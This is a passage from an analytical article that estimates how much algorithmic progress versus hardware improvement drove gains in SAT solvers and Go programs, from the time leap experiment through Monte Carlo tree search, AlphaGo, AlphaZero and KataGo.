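| Old solvers, combined | 87 | 124 |
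| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **New solvers, average** | **94** | **191** |
| New solvers, combined | 124 | 198 |

On average, a new solver on the new computer solved 138 more formulas than an old solver on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues did not divide this gain between the two causes, but the Shapley formula can do so using their averages:

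software's part = ½ (94 − 53) + ½ (191 − 80) = 76

hardware's part = ½ (80 − 53) + ½ (191 − 94) = 62

Software therefore accounts for 55% of the gain and hardware for 45%. These shares are averages of two very different results, depending on which upgrade comes first. Better software accounts for 41 of the 138 formulas (30%) if it comes before the new computer and 111 (80%) if it comes after.

The order matters so much because just over half of the gain appears only when both the solvers and the computer are new. New solvers alone add 41 solved formulas and a new computer alone adds 27, for a total of 68. The other 70 need both, and the Shapley formula splits them equally between solvers and hardware.

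A time limit can make it look as if modern solvers only show their strength on fast machines, even when the gains from software and hardware are completely independent. Suppose a formula takes an old solver 40,000 seconds on the old computer, and the new solver and the new computer each make the work eight times faster. Either one alone brings the time down to 5,000 seconds, far over the 900-second limit. Together they bring it down to 625, so the formula would be among the 70 that need both. If a formula starts at 6,000 seconds, either improvement alone brings it down to 750, so it counts toward the gain from each. The number of formulas that need both therefore depends heavily on how hard the chosen formulas are and where the limit is.

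Several solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth show an extreme case. He wrote them all in the same style and without hardware tricks, so they differ mainly in their algorithms. His DPLL solver solved six formulas on the old computer and four on the new one, while his basic CDCL solver solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. Most of the formulas were so hard for DPLL that a faster computer made no difference.

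### Wrong answers and a corrected experiment

Grasp gained only three formulas from the new computer, while siege gained 56. Fichte and colleagues noticed this but did not explain it. The likely reason is a bug, since they counted every answer as a solved formula without checking that it was right.

Biere and colleagues, who called the experiment "bogus", found that both Grasp and zChaff wrongly reported that a formula from the 2012 competition had a solution. zChaff answered in less than a tenth of a second, without guessing the value of any variable. According to Johannes Kepler University Linz's *Winners of the SAT Competition from 2002*, all nine solutions that zChaff's 2002 version produced in a test were incorrect.

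In a corrected version published in 2021, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers and found nine wrong ones from zChaff. They also found that a bug in the part of Grasp that reads the formula made the solver behave unpredictably. A solver that misreads a formula may finish quickly on any computer, which would explain why Grasp hardly gained from a faster one. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, when they ran repaired versions of old solvers on 5,355 formulas. Grasp solved 795 and Chaff solved 1,715, whereas in the original time leap experiment Grasp had appeared to be the better of the two on both computers.

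For the corrected experiment, Fichte and colleagues replaced Grasp and zChaff with Jerusat and Forklift, two solvers from 2003. They also ran the new computer at 2.6 GHz instead of 3 GHz, because processors can't reliably keep up their maximum speed.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| **Old solvers, average** | **41** | **91** |
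| Old solvers, combined | 53 | 134 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |
| **New solvers, average** | **92** | **186** |
| New solvers, combined | 124 | 198 |

At least one surprising result disappeared in the corrected experiment. Knuth's DPLL solver with preprocessing had originally solved 45 formulas on the new computer, more than his CDCL solver had solved on the old one. After the correction, the DPLL solver with preprocessing solved 12 on each computer.

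The correction shrank Team SW's average lead from 14 formulas to two, although Biere and colleagues had expected it to make the new software look much better. They were right about zChaff, whose total on the new computer fell from 71 to 62. But Fichte and colleagues also added Forklift, a better solver than either of the two they removed.

### Why the best-of-team result differs

In the original experiment, the two teams tied at 124 formulas solved when each team's three solvers were combined, even though the new solvers were better on average. Combining helped the old solvers more. On the new computer, siege solved 93 formulas and the other two old solvers added 31 that it had missed. On the old computer, Glucose solved 106 and the other two new solvers added only 18.

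Wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears in the corrected results. In those, combining the old solvers added 29 formulas and combining the new ones added 19, which put Team HW ahead by 134 to 124. The new solvers may be more alike. For example, the developers of the MapleSAT series built on Glucose, so two of the three new solvers share much of their design.

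MapleSat19 also held Team SW back. It solved more formulas than any other solver on the new computer in the original experiment, but on the old computer it solved 29 fewer than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but they suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern processors, which have much larger caches (small, fast memories on the chip). They also considered that it might have run out of memory, because it keeps a record of the learned clauses it has deleted, but they saw no sign of that.

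Lingeling, which was on neither team, fits this explanation. In the corrected experiment, its 2013 version solved 85 formulas on the old computer and its 2019 version only 67. On the new computer the difference was smaller, 186 against 178. MiniSat's 2008 version solved 83 on the old computer, 11 more than MapleSat19.

Some solvers even change their strategy after a fixed time. Biere and colleagues describe how MapleSAT's 2016 version switches to a different way of choosing variables after 2,500 seconds, by which point a slow computer has done much less of the search than a fast one. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress is therefore adaptation to newer hardware, and that benefit is lost when a new solver runs on an old machine.

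### Do algorithms matter at least as much as hardware?

Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have had at least as much impact as hardware, and kept this conclusion in the corrected version. The next table applies the earlier calculation to the published totals for both sets of results. Fichte and colleagues did not calculate these figures themselves.

| | New solvers alone add | New computer alone adds | Both together add | Software's Shapley share |
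|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, average solver | 41 | 27 | 138 | 55% |
| Original, combined team | 37 | 37 | 111 | 50% |
| Corrected, average solver | 51 | 49 | 145 | 51% |
| Corrected, combined team | 71 | 81 | 145 | 47% |

Software's share stays close to half throughout. Its lead was clearest in the original averages, but those included the two faulty solvers. The number of formulas that needed both improvements is less stable. It falls from 70 to 45 in the corrected averages and to zero for the combined teams, whose separate gains of 71 and 81 add up to more than the total gain of 145. The new solvers together solve 198 of the 200 formulas on the new computer, so they had almost no room to do better.

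Comparing individual solvers also favours software, but only slightly once the answers have been checked. Pairing each member of Team SW with each member of Team HW gives nine comparisons. Team SW wins eight of them in the original results, and in the corrected results it wins five, loses three and ties one. (The two versions of the paper give scores of 7 to 1 and 4 to 3, each missing a narrow win for MapleSat19.)

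The choice of old solvers matters more than any of these differences. Fichte and colleagues tested several others from the same period, and their corrected results show how different teams would have done. A team of Jerusat, BerkMin and the first version of siege would have solved an average of 81 formulas on the new computer, well behind Team SW's 92. With Forklift and two later versions of siege, Team HW would have averaged 106 and won easily. "About as much" therefore describes the result better than "at least as much". *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) comes closer to this when it cites the experiment as a sign that algorithms were "just as impactful" as hardware.

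The dates slightly favor the algorithms, because the computers are 20 years apart and the solvers in the corrected experiment are only 13 to 16 years apart. On these formulas, about 15 years of work on solvers helped as much as replacing a Pentium III with a Xeon. However, the experiment made no use of the new computer's extra cores and little use of its extra memory. Raising the memory limit to 1 GB made hardly any difference to the solvers that Fichte and colleagues tried, but larger formulas might have needed more.

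This result may be compatible with Grace's estimates, even though they put SAT solvers well behind Moore's law. The speed of a single core grew much more slowly than the number of transistors, so algorithms could keep up with core speed while falling far behind Moore's law. A solver that takes 10% less time each year, the middle of her range, becomes about five times faster in 15 years, and one that takes 19% less time, her average for industrial and handcrafted problems, becomes about 24 times faster. In the corrected experiment, the new computer's clock was 5.6 times as fast as the old one's, and a modern core also does more work in each cycle.

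### Rerunning 30 years of solvers on one computer

Biere and colleagues also objected that the time leap challenge used only a few solvers and a single collection of formulas. For the SAT Museum, their collection of historical solvers, they ran competition winners from 1992 onwards on identical machines from 2016. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per formula and up to 127 GB of memory. This design measures only the software's contribution, but it covers many more solvers and formulas than the time leap challenge.

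Biere and colleagues also repaired the old programs before running them. Some had fixed limits on clause length and silently cut off anything longer, so they were solving a different formula. The repairs and other changes came to 9,758 lines. In the 2023 study, no two repaired solvers gave contradictory answers.

Their latest rerun, which Biere and colleagues presented in May 2024, added the 2023 competition and a collection of 5,355 formulas from the competition's anniversary track in 2022. These are the numbers of formulas that some of the solvers solved:

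| Solver | 2004 competition (324 formulas) | 2022 competition (400) | 2023 competition (400) | Anniversary track (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 5 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| zChaff (2004) | 113 | 32 | 57 | 1,890 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 210 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 239 | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 255 | 245 | 203 | 3,703 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 264 | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
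| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 261 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

The software gain depends greatly on the formulas. MapleSat19 solved about twice as many as zChaff on the anniversary track, similar to the gain from new solvers on the new computer in the corrected time leap experiment. On the 2022 competition's formulas, it solved nearly eight times as many. It isn't clear that algorithms would also account for a larger share of the progress on those formulas, because nobody has measured how the new solvers would do on them with old hardware. Some of those runs would be impossible, because Kissat-MAB needed up to 8.6 GB of memory on the 2022 formulas and the Pentium III computer had 1.5 GB.

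Progress after 2008 looks slower on the anniversary track. MiniSat solved 1,137 more formulas than zChaff, from four years earlier, and Kissat-MAB, from 13 years later, solved 926 more than MiniSat. But counting solved formulas exaggerates the slowdown, because the easier ones run out first and those that remain may need a much larger speedup. This problem is worse in the time leap collection. In the corrected experiment, MiniSat already solved 173 of its 200 formulas on the new computer, so the next 11 years of progress could add at most 27 more.

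SBVA-CaDiCaL, the 2023 solver that adds variables to write some groups of clauses more briefly, solved 53 more of that year's formulas than the previous year's winner. But it did worse than Kissat-MAB on the 2022 formulas and on the anniversary track. Biere and colleagues suspect that the competition's rules contributed to its lead in 2023, because teams have to submit formulas and several had submitted ones that suited their techniques. CaDiCaL's 2019 version, which lacks SBVA-CaDiCaL's new technique, solved 256 of the 2023 formulas, more than the winners of 2020, 2021 and 2022.

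In the same presentation, Biere and colleagues reported that a new version of Kissat solved 301 of the 2022 formulas and 290 of the 2023 ones, more than any earlier solver they had tested on either collection.

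## Go programs before neural networks

SAT researchers could run old and new solvers on the same computer, but the record for Go consists mostly of games against people, which programs played on whatever hardware their developers had at the time. Grace therefore estimated hardware's contribution and subtracted it, as she did for chess. She concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades and that hardware accounted for around half of the improvement.

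### Why the methods of chess failed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, largely by counting each side's remaining pieces. The standard method, alpha-beta search, skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. A faster computer lets the program look further ahead and play better.

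Looking ahead is much harder in Go than in chess. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), one move by each player can lead to 400 positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Scoring a position is harder too. All stones are alike, and a group that looks safe may be lost 30 moves later, so the number of stones is a poor guide to who is winning. Searching deeper doesn't help much if the scores are wrong.

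### Kyu, dan, stones and Elo

Go players measure strength in grades. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu. The next grade is 1 dan, and amateurs rise from there to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own dan grades, which are much closer together in strength.

One amateur grade corresponds to one handicap stone, so a 3-kyu player needs about five stones for an even chance against a 3-dan player. The weaker player takes Black and places these stones before White's first move. In a game without a handicap, White gets a few points, called komi, for moving second. A one-stone handicap only removes komi, so computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½.

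On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

A handicap stone has no fixed value in Elo points. The European Go Federation's ratings put 100 points between neighbouring grades, but these are not quite Elo points, because the win rate for a given difference depends on the players' level. Baudiš and Gailly (2012), in *PACHI*, measured a stone at about 70 Elo points when their program Pachi played Fuego, another strong program. They add that a stone would be worth more if Pachi played itself. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, says in *Go questions*, a forum thread with Daniel Shawul, that the five stones top programs then needed against professionals were worth more than 1,000 Elo points, or over 200 each.

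### Hand-written programs

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, his program estimated territory with an influence function, in which each stone spreads its effect over the points around it. The programs of the 1980s and 1990s added large collections of handwritten patterns and rules, and small searches for local questions such as whether a group could escape capture. At first a few amateurs did this work, but from about 1990 more programmers worked on Go full time.

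More computation did little for these programs. According to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly improved play from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs kept using them to search deeper. GNU Go, one such free program, has numbered levels that set how much computation it does per move. Weston (2008) recalled on a mailing list that level 8 was the best of the usual settings, with level 9 a little worse and level 10 worse again. Levels above 10 seemed to play better but took far longer.

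### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Coulom presented a search method that doesn't need a hand-written scoring function, and his Crazy Stone won a computer tournament with it on the small 9×9 board. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, judges a position by playing it out to the end many times and counting the wins. For each move in the real game, the program repeats four steps thousands of times:

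1. Selection: starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves through a tree of positions that it has already stored.
2. Expansion: when it leaves the stored tree, it adds a new position.
3. Playout: it plays from there to the end of the game with partly random moves.
4. Update: it records the win or loss at every position it passed through in the tree.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move that it has tried most often.

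The selection step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has barely tried. Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, gives this rule, which favours the move with the highest score:

score = W/N + c × √(ln t / N)

W is the number of playouts that the move has won, N is the number it has had, t is the total for all moves and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 30 playouts:

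| Move | Wins / playouts | Win rate | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 15 | 0.600 | 0.476 | 1.076 |
| B | 4 / 9 | 0.444 | 0.615 | 1.059 |
| C | 2 / 6 | 0.333 | 0.753 | 1.086 |

The program tries C next, although C has the lowest win rate, because six playouts are weak evidence. If the new playout is a loss, C's score drops to 0.986 and the program tries A next. If it is a win, C's score rises to 1.129 and the program tries C again. At positions where the opponent is to move, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

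The error in a move's estimated win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts, so halving it takes four times as many playouts. Coulom estimated that measuring a win rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000. Faster hardware reduces the error by running more playouts in the same time, and several processors can run playouts at once.

The new method quickly brought large gains. Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) report in *MoGo* that their program entered its first tournaments in July 2006 with a rating of 1,650 Elo on a 9×9 server and reached 1,920 by the beginning of August. Hardware progress can't explain a gain of 270 points in a few weeks. David Fotland rebuilt his hand-written program, The Many Faces of Go, around the new search, and it became five stones stronger.

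Playouts also improved. Pachi's playouts are only partly random, because its rules favour moves that capture or rescue threatened groups or make good local shapes. When Baudiš and Gailly switched off the capture rule, Pachi lost 700 Elo points at 20,000 playouts per move and 949 at 250,000, so the rule helped more when the program had more computation.

### A stone a year

Grace's oldest results come from the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000. Each year's winner could play for a prize against young trainee professionals of about 6 dan, with larger prizes for smaller handicaps. The handicap at which programs could win fell by a little under one stone a year. The record dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point it didn't change for three years. Some of this unevenness arose because the rules changed the handicap in steps of two stones. Grace found no readily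 available data on the hardware or time limits.

In one of these contests, in 1997, three trainees each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, an 11-stone handicap, and two of them lost. According to computer-go.info, that result puts Handtalk at around 6 kyu, the level of a decent club player.

Later ratings come from the KGS Go Server, a website where people and programs play each other. Zen19, a version of one of the best programs, gained close to one dan a year there from 2009 to 2013. Grace also collected ratings of programs that entered KGS tournaments from 2005 on. A separate list of KGS ratings confirmed a pace of about one stone a year. These programs could run on any hardware, and their developers tended to bring better machines to more important tournaments.

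The long-term rate of improvement is less certain than the recent one. Fotland warned that estimates from before the KGS server are poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments and so lacked proper ratings. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) describes progress on a server for Go programs as slow from 2006 to 2012, which fits a sudden gain from tree search followed by smaller improvements.

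### What a doubling of computation was worth

Grace estimated hardware's contribution from two experiments that varied the number of playouts without changing the programs. Don Dailey's 2008 study tested MoGo and a much weaker program, FatMan, at a series of levels, doubling the computation at each one. The other experiment, from 2011, tested Pachi. In both, a doubling added roughly 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less at the top. Grace converts the 100-point gain into a win rate of about 65% against the same program with half the computing power.

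Dailey's study also gives a rough efficiency factor. FatMan started with 1,024 playouts and MoGo with 64, which made them about equally strong, so MoGo needed one-sixteenth as many. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would take eight years to provide a 16-fold gain. But the comparison ignores how long each playout took. It also doesn't measure progress between two dates, because the two programs were in use at the same time.

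Pachi's results are more relevant to ordinary Go than Dailey's, because Pachi played on the full board rather than 9×9. Baudiš and Gailly raised Pachi's playouts from 15,625 to 8 million per move and kept its opponent, Fuego, at 550,000. Each doubling added about 100 Elo points when the two programs had equal resources and about 50 at the highest playout counts. Pachi's strength showed no sign of levelling off, but a game at 8 million playouts per move took more than nine hours.

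The gain looks larger when a program plays against itself. Going from one core to two added 380 points in games between two copies of Pachi, but only 150 against Fuego. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, had MoGo play against a copy with half as many playouts. The Elo figures in this table are conversions of their win rates:

| Playouts (more against fewer) | Win rate, 9×9 | Elo gain, 9×9 | Win rate, 19×19 | Elo gain, 19×19 |
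|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, doubling the computation added more than six times as much playing strength at the bottom of the range as at the top. Any single figure for the gain from a doubling therefore depends on how much computation the program already has.

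Some weaknesses didn't go away with more computation. Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first. In one position the race was already decided, so the program should have played elsewhere. It did so every time with 1,000 playouts, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. In another position it had to continue the race, and with 1,000 playouts it found a right move 32% of the time. Hints from a small program written for such races raised this to 79%, but they never made MoGo win more games overall. Huang and Müller (2013), in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, also tested ten leading programs on other difficult positions. A few of the best apparently handled most of these correctly in their playouts, but searching the whole board rarely helped.

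Extra computation also helped less against people than against other programs. Coulom found that an improvement measured against another Monte Carlo program usually gained half as many points against GNU Go, and perhaps even fewer against people. He expected Crazy Stone to lose to professionals even if it ran a million times faster, which is 20 doublings of speed.

### Reconstructing "around half"

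Grace doesn't give a conversion between stones and Elo or show how she arrived at half. This formula gets there from her figures:

hardware's share = (doublings per year × Elo per doubling) / (stones per year × Elo per stone)

Under Moore's law, computing power doubles every two years. If each doubling adds 100 Elo points, faster hardware adds 50 points a year. Go programs improved by one stone a year. If a stone also equals 100 Elo points, hardware accounts for half of that improvement and better algorithms for the other half.

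The value of a stone is the weakest part of this calculation. The table shows hardware's share for the three values given earlier, with different assumptions about hardware:

| Doubling time and gain per doubling | Stone = 70 Elo | Stone = 100 Elo | Stone = 200 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, 100 Elo | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 18 months, 100 Elo | 95% | 67% | 33% |
| 1 year, 100 Elo | 143% | 100% | 50% |
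| 2 years, 50 Elo | 36% | 25% | 13% |

A hardware share above 100% would mean that the programs themselves had got worse, so at least one of the assumptions behind that figure must be wrong.

Pachi's own figures, 100 points per doubling and 70 per stone, match each other best, because both come from games against Fuego. With these figures, hardware's share of the progress is 71%. But Grace's figure of one stone a year comes from games against people, and Pachi's results against people on KGS suggest a much smaller share. According to Baudiš and Gailly, Pachi ranked 1 dan there with eight threads (parallel streams of computation) and 3 dan on 64 machines with 22 threads each. It gained two stones from 176 times as many threads, or about 7.5 doublings. At this rate, Moore's law would add only 0.13 stones a year, or 13% of the total. This estimate is probably too low, since Pachi used a cluster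 less efficiently than it would have used one faster machine.

A hardware share of one half lies between these estimates, but they are too far apart to confirm it. The share also can't have been half throughout all three decades. Both of Grace's experiments used Monte Carlo programs, but for most of the period Go programs were hand-written, and those gained much less from faster machines. Hardware's share in those years was probably well below half.

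Thompson and colleagues seem to reach a similar answer by a different method. They collected games that programs played against people from the 1970s to the era of AlphaGo, the neural-network program that beat top professionals, and found that programs improved by an average of 84 Elo points a year. The computing power that Go programs used had grown by 95% a year since 1990, and a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 points, or 74 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 49% of the variation in strength.

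Multiplying Thompson and colleagues' figures gives about 71 points a year from growth in computing power, or 85% of the yearly gain. The 49% does not measure this share. The 85% overstates what computing power did by itself, because later programs also had better algorithms, and comparing strength with computing power alone gives computing power the credit for both. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their result includes the changes in algorithms that programs needed to use the extra power. Programs with the same computing power also differed in strength, typically by about 400 points, which is equivalent to more than five doublings of computing power.

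### What subtraction cannot separate

Monte Carlo tree search made Go programs stronger and also helped them benefit more from faster computers. Suppose a hand-written program gains nothing from four doublings of speed, while a tree-search program is 300 Elo points stronger on the old computer and gains another 100 with each doubling. The total gain is 700 points. If the algorithm came first, it would add 300 points and the faster computer would add 400. If the faster computer came first, it would add nothing and the algorithm would add all 700. The Shapley formula averages the algorithm's gains in these two cases, crediting it with 500 points, or 71% of the total. Grace suggests running historical programs on modern hardware to separate the two contributions.

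Larger budgets cause a different error, because a hardware estimate that allows only for Moore's law wrongly credits algorithms with most of the strength gained by using more machines. MoGo's developers began using supercomputers in 2008, and Baudiš and Gailly found that Pachi was about three stones stronger on 64 machines than on one. If programs improve by a stone a year, borrowing a cluster that size for a tournament looks like three years of progress.

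Faster computers also helped developers improve the programs themselves. Baudiš and Gailly tuned more than 80 settings in Pachi, and at most one experiment in ten made it stronger. Most of the tests they report took 5,000 games each. A developer with a faster machine can run more of these tests and find more improvements. Those improvements are then counted as algorithmic progress when the gain from running on faster hardware is subtracted from the total.

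## Go programs with neural networks

Until 2015, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search and played at the level of strong amateurs. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo kept the tree search of the earlier programs but used neural networks to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions.

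### Two networks inside a tree search

AlphaGo's policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on games that the policy network played against itself. During a game, AlphaGo judged positions by combining the value network's estimate with the results of ordinary playouts.

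The policy network changes which moves the search tries. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give this rule, which selects the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). P is the policy network's probability for the move, while N and c mean the same as in Crazy Stone's rule. Here is an invented example with c = 1 after 36 visits:

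| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The program tries A again. Crazy Stone's rule has no P, so it would try C next. Without a policy network, a search spends much of its time on moves that any good player would dismiss.

### How a program learns from its own games

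AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, used no human games. It has one network with two outputs, the move probabilities and the value, and it doesn't use playouts at all. Training starts with random weights and repeats these steps:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, running 1,600 simulations (passes through the search tree) for each move. Some added randomness makes it try unusual moves.
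2. For each position, the program stores how often the search visited each move and who eventually won the game.
3. The program adjusts the network's weights so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's visit shares, and its value gets closer to the actual result.
4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

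In step 3, the adjustments reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result (1 or −1) and v is the network's prediction of it. The sum runs over all moves. For each move, π is the share of the search's visits that went to that move, and p is the network's probability for it. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

Training works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict the moves the search finds, so the next search starts from better guesses. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without any search, and 5,185 with search.

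Silver and colleagues tested whether human games would have helped by training a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network correctly predicted 54% of professionals' moves, compared with 49% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within its first 24 hours of training.

AlphaZero generalised the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped the test in step 4 and updated a single network continually. They also stopped using equivalent rotations and reflections of the Go board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight training examples for each position. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. *Learning to Play* (2026) also highlights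 this result.

### Stronger play on smaller machines

The published Elo ratings come from a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Version | Elo | Match hardware | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
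| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | over 10²³ |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | 4 TPUs | about 2.5 × 10²² |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | about 3 × 10²³ |
| AlphaZero (December 2017) | beat 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 | 4 TPUs | about 5 × 10²² |

The training figures for AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee come from Epoch AI, as does the lower limit for AlphaGo Master. DeepMind's papers give enough detail to work out the others. The 3-day version of AlphaGo Zero has a network of 20 blocks, or groups of layers, which needs about 16 billion floating-point operations to evaluate a position. It played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, self-play took

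16 billion × 1,600 × 200 × 4.9 million ≈ 2.5 × 10²² FLOP

The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games with a network twice as large as the three-day version's. AlphaZero played 21 million games with the smaller network and 800 simulations per move.

Almost all of this compute goes into playing games. Adjusting AlphaZero's weights took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and self-play took nearly 400 times as much. Epoch AI lists AlphaZero's training compute as 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so its figure probably leaves out self-play. Its figures for AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee may be too low for the same reason.

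The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days was rated 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee and used four TPUs in matches instead of 48. Its training took roughly 160 times as much compute, so a comparison of match hardware alone would overstate the role of better algorithms by crediting them with nearly all of the gain.

AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months between its two matches in 2015 and 2016, about as much as Go programs had gained in seven years at the long-run average of 84 points a year. Its methods were new, but it also used far more computation than other programs. According to Epoch AI's figures, training AlphaGo Fan took about 800 times as much compute as AlexNet, the leading image recogniser of 2012. AlphaGo Lee used about five times as much as AlphaGo Fan, with larger networks and faster chips.

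Few earlier AI systems had used as much compute as these Go programs. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) dates the start of a new class of large training runs, which used 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones, to AlphaGo in late 2015. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models to exceed 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI found no other model on a similar scale until 2020.

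One experiment in the AlphaGo Zero paper comes closer to isolating the algorithm. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games and gave each program five seconds per move. Using residual connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, improved play by over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, partly because a single network is faster to run. Because time per move was fixed, the gain from residual connections already accounts for the residual networks' slower speed. But those networks had about three times as many layers, so they took more compute to train.

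### Was AlphaZero eight times as efficient?

Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with 8 times less compute about a year later, a halving time of four months. They multiplied two numbers. AlphaZero's training run had used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero had caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

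They warn that this was one group's work over a short period, so the rate shouldn't be compared with the progress of a whole research field. The 4.4 is also uncertain because it comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, whose estimates aim to be right within a factor of two or three. If both estimates behind the ratio were off by a factor of two in opposite directions, the result could be anything from 2 to 32.

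A more serious problem is that the two numbers seem to refer to different versions of AlphaGo Zero. By the operation counts above, the 40-day version used nearly six times as much compute as AlphaZero, which roughly fits the 4.4, while the 3-day version used only about half as much. But AlphaZero is known to have matched only the 3-day version, and Silver and colleagues state that they did not try to repeat the longer training. The estimate therefore probably combines the compute of the stronger 40-day version with the playing strength of the 3-day version.

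The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers also report when each program overtook AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero did so after 36 hours, halfway through its 3-day run, and AlphaZero after 165,000 of its 700,000 training steps. If each program played games at a steady rate and a game lasts 200 moves, each had run about 800 billion simulations by then, with networks of about the same size. By this estimate, AlphaZero learned Go no more efficiently than AlphaGo Zero. Its advance was to learn three games with one method and without using Go's symmetries.

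This calculation uses the 2017 version of the AlphaZero paper, while Hernandez and Brown cite the 2018 version for the program's strength. The training run may have changed between the two versions, but a longer run would make the efficiency gain even smaller.

Hernandez and Brown also argue that measurements like theirs miss the largest gains, because they can begin only after some system has reached a given level of performance. For example, they suggest that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for learning video games, until it could play Go like AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody has tried this, so the figure is a guess, but the example shows why comparing AlphaGo's successors with each other reveals little about how much AlphaGo itself improved on earlier methods.

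### How KataGo cut the cost of training

The open-source program KataGo provides better evidence of algorithmic progress. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. Both trained on the same type of GPU, so GPU time is a reasonable measure of compute. ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on an average of 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, about 50 times less. Estimating compute from network size and the number of positions evaluated gives a similar factor.

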